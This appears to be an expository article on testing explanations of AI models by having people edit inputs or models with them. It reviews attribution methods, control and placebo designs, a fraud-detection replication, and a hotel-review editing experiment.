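# Testing explanations of AI models by the edits people make with them

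## Explanation methods and the ways of testing them

An explanation method produces a human-readable account of what drove the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Such methods exist because engineers train most modern models instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An explanation should recover part of that rule, such as which words in a message led a spam filter to reject it or which region of an X-ray led to a diagnosis.

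An explanation can be wrong and still look as convincing as a correct one, so researchers care about both faithfulness and usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Usefulness is how much better people do a stated task with the explanation than without it. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, a full list of a model's numbers is perfectly faithful but doesn't help a reader.

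One way to test an explanation is to have people act on it. They rewrite a message, cover part of an X-ray or switch off part of the model, and the experimenter checks whether the output changes as they intended. A guided edit is a change that a person chooses after seeing an explanation. Tests of any kind with people are rare in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that a search of 18,254 papers found 128 (0.7%) with some kind of human evaluation. The search relied on keywords, so it probably missed some.

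### What explanations look like

The simplest model to explain is a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It gives each class a score, and the score of the class it picks is its confidence. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran an image classifier on a photograph showing an acoustic guitar. The classifier picked "electric guitar" with a confidence of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. Their explanation of the mistake highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments.

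That explanation is an attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. An attribution for an image is usually a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. Three attribution methods recur in the experiments.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain a text classifier's output, it makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weighted sum g minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the model, z is a copy and π(z) is its closeness to the original, and g can use only a handful of words. The weights on those words are the explanation. If a model predicts flu from a patient's record, LIME might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive weights and "no fatigue"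 a negative one. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one nudges an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that the gradient alone can mislead. Take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, as if the input had no influence, yet with an input of 0 the output would have been 0. Their remedy is to choose a baseline that stands for absence, such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

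IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output and i is the index of one part of the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. When the input has many parts, their scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, image models whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid in the last such layer by the average gradient of the score for the class being explained with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. The maps are rough,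 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper mainly uses, and they do not show whether the score depended on the cat's stripes or its ears.

Other explanations concern a model's components, the parts inside it that can be changed separately. The most familiar component is the neuron, which combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. A component description states in words what activates a component or what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. That description wouldn't help someone stop the model from writing "John", whereas a description of what the neuron adds would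 at least suggest which neuron to switch off. Switching a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, is called ablation. Ablating one neuron may not be enough, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

For some years, most researchers thought neurons were poor units for explaining models. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first one's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From a layer of 512 neurons they obtained more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal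 language and Hebrew text. Opinion has since moved partly back toward neurons. In 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence and could study a network's own neurons directly, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Free text is a newer form of explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe another model's internal activity in plain English. The training rewards descriptions from which a third model can rebuild the activity, but does not directly reward faithfulness, so these descriptions need testing as much as heatmaps do.

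### Four ways to test an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, and most later work on testing builds on it. In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners use the explanation in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question.

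Their middle level includes a task they called counterfactual simulation. A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to work out what must change for the model to give a specified different output. Guided edits developed from this task. Most researchers relied on three other tests before turning to guided edits.

The test that takes the least effort is automatic deletion, in which a program removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. A steep fall counts as a sign that the explanation is faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may fall only because an image with scrambled pixels is unlike anything in the training data. They could find no empirical test that distinguished the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution. Some researchers retrain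 the classifier after each round of deletion so that altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but the explanation was about the original classifier.

In a simulation test, people predict the model's output instead of changing it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned over $50,000. The participants were undergraduates with some computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and predicted once more. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the model's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

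Hase and Bansal had a program make the alterations instead of people because this was "more scalable than soliciting creative responses". The name "counterfactual simulation" has had two meanings since then. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to mean prediction. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), it means that the participant changes an attribute to get a different output, much as in the 2017 proposal.

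The 2,166 responses showed two clear gains. LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, and a method that explains an output by pointing to a similar stored case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9 to 10 points. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly, so it is risky to judge an explanation only by asking people what they think of it.

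Anchor, a method that looks for conditions sufficient for an output, failed in a way that matters for editing. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor returned the single word "bittersweet". When the review was altered to begin "A teary film", the classifier labelled it negative. Editors need to know what happens when a condition is removed, and knowing that the condition is sufficient for the output doesn't tell them.

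Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used simulation to check the deletion scores. They collected data from 1,150 people online. Each participant studied 15 images with the classifier's outputs over three rounds, with or without saliency maps, and after each round predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, a bias that Ribeiro and colleagues had first deliberately built into a model by training it on wolves in snow. For this classifier, participants who studied Grad-CAM maps were 1.34 times as accurate as those who saw no maps. For a leaf classifier, the ratio was 1.13 with the best methods. No method helped participants predict the outputs of a classifier that confused kit foxes with red foxes.

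Deletion scores did not predict how useful the methods were to people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where to look but not what matters there. A highlighted ear, for example, could matter for its width or for its pointed shape. Their comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, and it does not prove that deletion scores are a bad measure of faithfulness, because a faithful map may still be hard to read. But it does show that a good deletion score should not be taken as evidence that an explanation will help people.

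The remaining test measures how much explanations help people make their own decisions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 laypeople and 11 experts judge whether an image classifier's label was right. On a mix of ordinary images and images doctored to fool the classifier, laypeople who saw only its confidence were correct 72.4% of the time. Those shown Grad-CAM maps were correct 72.6% of the time, and those shown three similar training images 76.1%. With dog breeds, one kind of map lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also computed three automatic scores for how well a map matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was never above 0.22. Unlike deletion scores, these scores credit a map for highlighting the object whether or not the model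 used the object to choose its label.

In another of their comparisons, some participants saw maps from a program that picks out the most conspicuous object and has no access to the classifier. They were correct 72.1% of the time, about as often as the Grad-CAM group. Decision tests score people on reaching the true answer, and an explanation can help with that, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes a similar point by reanalysing two older experiments. In one of them, on the sentiment of texts, the explanations held hardly any information about the correct answer that participants lacked, so participants had little to gain from them. Decision tests also don't always distinguish one kind of help from another. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues report an experiment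 in which 42 participants outperformed a model with systematic errors, and did equally well with a conversational assistant and a question-and-answer one.

### A guided-edit test step by step

Guided edits avoid some of these problems. Whether an edit worked depends on the model's behaviour, not on the true answer, and a person has to understand the explanation well enough to act on it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), in which participants edited hotel reviews, argues that people may know a few factors that matter without grasping how all the factors combine into an output. That partial knowledge can be enough to make a successful edit but not to predict the output correctly.

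With the film-review classifier, a test could run as follows.

1. Choose a model and some inputs, and record the outputs. Suppose the review of the bittersweet film comes out positive with a confidence of 0.95.
2. Show an explanation, such as the review with LIME's words highlighted. It can stay on screen during the edit, or appear only in practice rounds if the experimenter wants to know what people have learned from it.
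3. State a goal: make the classifier label the review negative, or lower its confidence as far as possible.
4. Set limits. The edited review must express the same opinion of the film, since otherwise participants could just write a bad review and any competent classifier would change its label. There is usually a time limit, and often a cap on how much they may change.
5. Let people edit. If they see the new confidence after each attempt they can also succeed by trial and error, which makes the explanation matter less.
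6. Rerun the model on the edited text x′. The usual measures are the fall in confidence in the original class, f(x) − f(x′), and whether the label flipped.
7. Compare groups, normally by subtracting the average fall among people who edited without an explanation, because many would have guessed some of the right words anyway.

The objection to deletion tests still applies to some edits made by people. A person who rewrites a sentence can keep it natural, but a person who covers part of a photograph produces much the same odd image as a program would.

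These steps describe edits to one input, which don't change the model. A person can also use an explanation to edit the model itself, which may change its behaviour on every input. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, partly because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME explanations for ten posts at a time and marked words to remove, and the experimenters retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in all and removed about 200 words. The classifier then did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

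Ablation changes the model too, if the component stays off. Switching off the "John" neuron to alter an answer about the Gospels may also alter answers about password crackers. The experimenter therefore has to rerun the model on inputs the edit wasn't meant to affect, as well as on the one that prompted it.

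## What a successful edit does and does not show

Suppose someone reads a film review in which the words LIME selected are highlighted, rewrites two of them, and the classifier's label flips from positive to negative. The highlights may have led the person to the right words, or the person might have flipped the label without them. We can't tell which from one edit, so we have to compare a group of people who see the highlights with a group who don't.

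### Why edits succeed or fail

Many edits succeed because of what people already know. For example, people can guess without an explanation that "delightful" makes a review look positive. Arora and colleagues limited the effect of prior knowledge by choosing a task on which people have few good hunches, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get about 60% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing, while the two classifiers in the experiment got 87.8% and 89.8%.

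People can also make successful edits by trial and error. Participants in that experiment watched the classifier's confidence update as they edited. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so over 30 reviews each person saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. With that much feedback, people can find some of the influential words by elimination. Live feedback is acceptable because people who debug models usually have it too, but every group in the experiment needs the same amount.

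Letting people change much of the text also makes success easy, because someone who can rewrite all of it can change almost any classifier's prediction. Arora and colleagues discarded submissions that deleted half of the original words, or in which the number of word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length. They then read the remaining edits and rejected any that changed the guest's experience of the hotel. Covering enough of an image lowers the model's score whichever part is covered, so a fair comparison requires covering random regions of equal area.

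Even an edit that fixes a real fault doesn't prove that the person understood it, and experts sometimes fix failures they have not diagnosed.

Failed edits are just as ambiguous. The explanation may be faithful, but the person may misread it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, found that people interpreted even deliberately simple saliency maps in widely varying ways. The person may also be unable to act on the explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an explanation can describe a model's decision perfectly and still be useless if acting on it would require people to change something they can't, such as their age.

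### Comparison groups

The basic remedy is a no-explanation control, a group that does the same task without seeing any explanation. Usefulness is then a difference between two averages:

U = mean(Y | explanation) − mean(Y | no explanation)

Y is the outcome of an edit, such as the fall in the classifier's confidence, or 1 if the label flipped and 0 if it didn't. If the experimenter assigns people to the groups at random and gives both groups the same feedback and edit allowance, prior knowledge and trial and error should contribute about equally to both averages and cancel out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines the same quantity for decisions and calls it the behavioural value of an explanation. This value is negative if the explanation makes people do worse.

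The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of seeing an explanation of any kind. Highlights might make people read more slowly, try harder or change more words, wherever the highlights happen to fall. To measure this, the experimenter gives a further group a random explanation, which has the same format but meaningless content. For a text, it could highlight the same number of words, chosen by chance. Content-specific usefulness is the advantage over that group:

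C = mean(Y | explanation) − mean(Y | random explanation)

The following numbers are invented. Three groups edit film reviews to lower the classifier's confidence.

| Group | Average fall in confidence, in percentage points (invented) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 |
| Random words highlighted | 28 |
| LIME's words highlighted | 30 |

Here U is 30 − 12 = 18 points and C is 30 − 28 = 2 points. Someone who ran only the first and last groups would credit LIME with all 18 points, although 16 of them came from having any highlights at all. If each group has 50 people and individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on each difference is about 6 points. The 18-point difference is then clearly real, but the 2-point difference could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 880 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of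 2 points.

C can also mislead on its own, because random highlights may distract people and make them do worse than the control group. If the three averages had been 12, 5 and 12, C would be 7 points even though people who saw LIME's highlights did no better on average than the control group. An experiment therefore needs all three groups.

Something close to the invented case has happened in a decision test. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit apparently did not depend on which words the heatmap highlighted.

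The prose counterpart of random highlights is a placebo, a text that looks like a reason but carries no relevant information. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, with language models as the judges. The explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. On the task of judging the size of the forecast's error, accuracy was 39.2% with the written explanation and 41.7% with the same data and attribution scores but no written explanation. The explanations raised the judges' confidence, but Lukassen and colleagues compared them with placebos and attribute the rise to the presence of text, not its content. People might respond differently than language models did.

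Informative explanations can help people learn more than placebo explanations do. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. A third saw informative explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". On later puzzles without explanations, the informative group outscored the placebo group, though the two groups were about equally satisfied. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the result isn't evidence that any particular explanation method works. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that very few studies of explanations include a placebo.

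### Oracle explanations and withheld explanations

When a method does no better than random highlights, the method may be poor, or it may be that no explanation could have helped with the task. An oracle explanation, built to be correct and easy to read, helps distinguish these cases. Im and colleagues use one as an approximate upper limit on how much saliency maps could help. For a film review, the experimenter could delete each word in turn, rerun the classifier, and highlight the word whose deletion lowers its confidence most. If people do well with that highlight and badly with LIME's, the result is evidence against LIME. If they do badly with both, the task may be too hard or the format too confusing, and the experiment provides little evidence about LIME.

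*Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to estimate the room for improvement in a decision task before recruiting anyone. It compares two imaginary decision-makers who both know exactly how inputs relate to correct answers. Only one of them sees the input, so the other always picks the action that scores best on average. If their scores are close, no explanation can much improve the score of a person who already picks that action.

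The same paper proves that an explanation computed from the input and the output adds nothing for the decision-maker who sees the input, because that person could already draw every conclusion the explanation supports. Explanations are useful only because real people can't draw all those conclusions on their own. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on who uses it, and one that helps novices may do nothing for experts.

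Experimenters also have to choose whether to keep the explanation visible. Im and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier work, a bird detector whose explanation highlights the upper half of the picture when the model detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Anyone who spots the pattern can predict every output while knowing nothing about how the model recognises birds. People can likewise edit an input successfully by deleting whatever is highlighted in yellow, without understanding the model. The highlights are still useful if people will have them when they do the real task. But experimenters can tell whether people have learned from the explanation only by taking it away and giving them new inputs.

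One of Arora and colleagues' classifiers was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. Highlights based on those weights are about as close to an oracle as a real method gets. With the highlights visible, participants flipped the label of 36.7% of reviews, against 8.2% in the control group. On new reviews without highlights, they flipped 16.0%, against 15.0% in the control group. Nearly all of the advantage in flipping labels therefore came from following the highlights. Participants may still have learned a little, because the classifier's confidence on the new reviews fell by an average of 3 points more than in the control group.

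Poor results in the later phase can also come from forgetting. Participants in Hase and Bansal's simulation test said they found it hard to retain what they had learned, so Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two training reviews instead of leaving all the tests to the end.

### Whether action is the right standard

All these comparisons judge explanations by what people do with them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability research, which tries to explain or analyse AI models, should all be judged this way. Orgad, Barez and colleagues call a piece of work actionable if its findings guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model. Only decisions that people would not otherwise have made count as actions, which is the idea behind the no-explanation control. They grade work on how precisely it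 specifies an action and how much evidence it gives that the action works.

They set several requirements for changes to a model. Intervening on the components that an explanation names should have the predicted effect, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and outperform ordinary methods such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve".

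Orgad and colleagues argue in part that successfully acting on a finding is evidence that it reflects the model and not an artefact of the analysis. That evidence can be weak. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines causal tracing, which looks for where a language model stores a fact by corrupting the model's internal activity and then restoring parts of it. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer already explained, although one would expect edits to work best in the layers that tracing picks out. An edit that changes a fact therefore doesn't confirm that tracing found where the model stored it. Orgad and colleagues partly address this problem by also asking whether the named component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do. The alternatives serve as a baseline, as random explanations do in tests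 of highlights.

Orgad and colleagues don't expect every project to lead to action. They call exploratory work essential to the field, and cite a 2021 paper that described some language-model layers as a kind of memory that pairs keys with values. The paper recommended no particular action, but it helped motivate later methods for editing facts. They also accept that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They intend actionability as a measure of the field's progress, and work without an immediate use can still have value.

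Moshkovitz and colleagues also want explanations to support action, but they see a problem that arises before evaluation. Most methods display information about a model without specifying what someone may change, who may change it and under what constraints. They argue that an intervention based on such an explanation is "ill-posed", even when the explanation is informative. A developer may be able to alter the training data or the model's parameters, while a domain expert may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. A request such as "don't produce unsafe text" doesn't correspond to any particular change inside the model, so trying to carry it out may break the model's behaviour elsewhere.

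To show how little attention these questions get, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked by hand. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Like Orgad and colleagues, Moshkovitz and colleagues leave room for basic research on model internals, and they accept that understanding a model may itself be the goal.

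Orgad and colleagues think the field has enough methods but needs better criteria for success, above all whether a finding enables a decision or an intervention. Moshkovitz and colleagues think such criteria mean little until researchers have defined the explanation's purpose and the available actions, so a failed intervention may show only that the task was badly specified.

A guided-edit test answers much of this second objection, because the experimenter specifies who acts, what they may change and what counts as success. But the result holds only for that kind of action. Highlights that help people flip a label by rewording a review may not help a developer decide which training examples to remove.

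### How design choices changed a result on fraud detection

A clearly specified task may still not resemble the real one. Two experiments on fraud detection reached different conclusions about the same explanation methods. Both tested decisions rather than edits, but designing an edit test involves many of the same choices.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline transactions that an online retailer's model was uncertain about. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the model's risk score. Each came from one of three methods: LIME; SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a score among the features; or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone, 51.0%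 when they also saw the risk score, and 56.5% to 59.7% when they saw explanations as well. Seeing the score seemed to make the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to reverse part of that effect.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, published at the AAAI conference on AI in 2024. Their team included four of the original researchers. They used the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but the transactions were new to the analysts.

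| Design choice | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50%, after resampling | 15%, the real rate |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy and related error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Conditions | Data alone, data with score, three explanation methods | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
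| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same questions in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The random explanations listed features picked by chance. The irrelevant ones listed details such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp.

The new measure treats a missed fraud as worse than a blocked customer. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, partly on the analysts' advice, it comes to

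regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

B is the value of the legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, F is the value of the fraudulent purchases they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 comes from assuming that a satisfied customer will later spend three times the value of the current purchase. Escalating counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes.

With the score alone, the analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue and took 51 seconds per transaction. With real explanations, they lost 9.7% to 11.6% and took 58 to 67 seconds. With random explanations, they lost 9.0% and took 56 seconds. The differences in revenue between the score alone and the real explanations were not statistically significant, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly. The analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with random ones, so they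 could apparently tell the two apart, but they did not make better decisions with the real ones.

The score's effect on accuracy also reversed, this time raising it from 76.6% to 82.2%. Adding explanations produced no significant further gain. On explanations, the two experiments differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

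The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may judge badly when half of the transactions are fraudulent. They also stress the choice of measure. Accuracy is a poor guide when only 15% of transactions are fraudulent, because someone who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Still, the new measure can't be the whole reason the benefit of explanations disappeared, since accuracy showed no clear benefit either. It was 80.9% to 83.2% with real explanations and 82.2% without.

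The order of the conditions also weakens the comparison with random explanations. All three analysts saw the SHAP explanations before any others, and the random and irrelevant ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would make the random ones look like less of a hindrance than they were.

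## Experiments in which people rewrite text

Arora and colleagues tested whether people learn anything from an explanation that they can still use once it is gone. Their hotel-review experiment, published at the AAAI conference on AI in 2022, is probably the most thorough guided-edit test on text. One of their two classifiers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The main result is odd because highlights from LIME and integrated gradients, which both analyse the classifier itself, did not help people edit new reviews, while word weights from a much simpler model that imitated BERT seemed to help. The weights clearly helped when a list of cue words came with them.

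### The hotel-review task

The reviews come from a public dataset of 1,600 texts about 20 hotels in Chicago. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the other half about stays they were asked to imagine. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) uses the same dataset and gives examples of the words a classifier picks up on. The word "Chicago" suggests that a review is fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. "My" and "I" also suggest a fake, while concrete words about the room, such as "small" and "bathroom", are more typical of genuine reviews.

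Arora and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used a trial with two reviews to screen out people who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing, or broke the editing rules. The main study had 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups. Two groups worked with a linear classifier and five with BERT. Each person earned $20 for a 90-minute session, plus 10 cents for every correct guess and 20 cents for every label they flipped.

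For each review, the participant first guessed whether the classifier had called it genuine or fake. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence and had three minutes to edit the text to lower that confidence. The label and confidence updated after each edit, and the task ended early if the label flipped. On the 20 training reviews, participants in the explanation groups also saw highlights, which updated as they typed. The 10 test reviews followed the same procedure without highlights. Training and test reviews alternated, so people had to remember what they had learned for only a few minutes, and the test phase gives little evidence of whether they would remember it the next day.

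Participants could paraphrase and could remove or change details that had no bearing on the guest's experience. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add "The staff was unfriendly". The cut-offs on deletions and total word changes ruled out only wholesale rewriting, since someone could replace 80 words of a 100-word review and stay within both. The main limit was the rule about meaning, which the researchers enforced by reading the edits. Such a rule has to allow changes that look trivial to a reader but matter to a classifier, such as the change to "We", which removes both "my" and "I".

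Some reviews are easier to flip than others, and the analysis has to allow for that. Arora and colleagues placed each participant at random in one of five cohorts. Everyone saw the same training reviews, but each cohort had its own test reviews, which its members shared whatever explanation they saw. The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects regression:

y = β₀ + β(treatment) + α(cohort)

Here y is an outcome, such as the percentage of labels flipped, and β₀ is its level in the no-explanation control. β(treatment) is the difference that a given explanation makes, and α(cohort) adjusts for whether a cohort happened to get easy or hard reviews. The regression is "mixed" because it treats the β terms as fixed numbers and the α terms as random draws from one distribution. The adjustment was small. The most successful group flipped 19.2 percentage points more test labels than the control group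 by simple subtraction, and 18.7 points more in the regression.

### What people could do with and without the highlights

Of the five groups that worked against BERT, one saw no explanation, one saw LIME's highlights, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. The other two saw explanations from a linear model that imitated BERT. Arora and colleagues trained this model to reproduce BERT's labels on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews they had downloaded, and its labels matched BERT's on 88.2% of them. One group saw each review with words highlighted according to the linear model's weights. The last group saw the same highlights plus a list of 40 global cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class, which was the same for every review.

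| Explanation during training | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Confidence removed, training (points) | Confidence removed, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Imitation model's word weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same plus 40 global cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

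The numbers are comparable within a column but not across phases, because the training and test reviews were different texts. For example, the linear classifier's control group never saw an explanation, yet its members flipped nearly twice as large a share of labels in the test as in training.

LIME made no difference to people editing text for BERT, even while they could see its highlights. Integrated gradients raised the share of flipped labels by 8.8 points while its highlights were visible (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 16.9), but the estimated gain in the test phase was only 1.2 points (−6.7 to 9.1). For the imitation's weights without the list, the estimated test-phase gain was 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4). Arora and colleagues write that these weights helped in both phases, but in the test phase neither the gain in flipped labels nor the gain in confidence was statistically significant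 at the 5% level. With the list, the test-phase gain in flipped labels was 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6), which is very unlikely to be chance.

The paper is also inconsistent about the linear classifier. The text gives the 3-point gain in confidence removed at test a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference so large would arise less than 5% of the time if the weights had no effect. The regression table marks it only as below 0.1. The table is probably right, because its 95% interval, from −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero. If so, only the imitation weights with the cue list clearly improved people's editing after the explanation was no longer shown.

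No explanation improved simulation, the guess that participants made before each edit. Average accuracy in the seven groups ranged from 53.1% to 60.5%, where chance is 50%. The group with the cue list, which was the best at editing BERT's reviews, guessed correctly 55.7% of the time, slightly below the BERT control group's 57.1%. The measure may have hidden some learning, since it pools all 30 guesses, including those made before people saw any explanation. For the imitation's weights alone, the interval for the effect on guessing runs from −2.0 to 8.8 points, so a useful benefit is still possible. Even so, the paper's best argument for editing tasks is that the same people working on the same reviews produced clear differences between explanations when they edited and none when they guessed.

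### How much credit the cue words deserve

The group given the list of 40 cue words also saw the same highlights as the group above it in the table, so the result doesn't show that global explanations, which describe a model's general habits, work better than local ones, which describe a single output. The gap between these two groups is the best available estimate of what the list added. In the regression, this gap is about 11 points of flipped labels in the test phase, with a margin of error of about 8 points, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. The list therefore probably helped, but the list alone might have worked as well as the combination, or much worse.

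A list can prompt edits that highlights can't. Highlights mark words that are already in the review, so they show people what to delete or replace. The list also shows people which words they could add to make a review look genuine to the classifier. Participants did use it this way. Of the words or phrases they inserted, 17.1% contained a cue word in training and 18.2% in the test, when the list was no longer visible. For deletions, the figures were 21.2% and 17.3%. Some of these edits would have happened anyway if the cue words include common ones such as "my", so the control group's use of the same words would be a better baseline than zero.

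The list may simply be easier to remember than highlights. With the list, the advantage over the control group in flipped labels fell from 25.6 points in training to 18.7 in the test. With the imitation's highlights alone it fell from 17.1 points to 7.3, and with the linear classifier's own weights from 29.3 to 2.6. People who saw only highlights had to work out the general pattern from markings that changed with every review, whereas the group with the list saw the same 40 words 20 times and, working online, could even have copied them onto paper. Nobody gave the linear classifier's participants a list of its top words, although the list would have been exactly right for that classifier. Giving them one would show how much of the benefit comes from the format.

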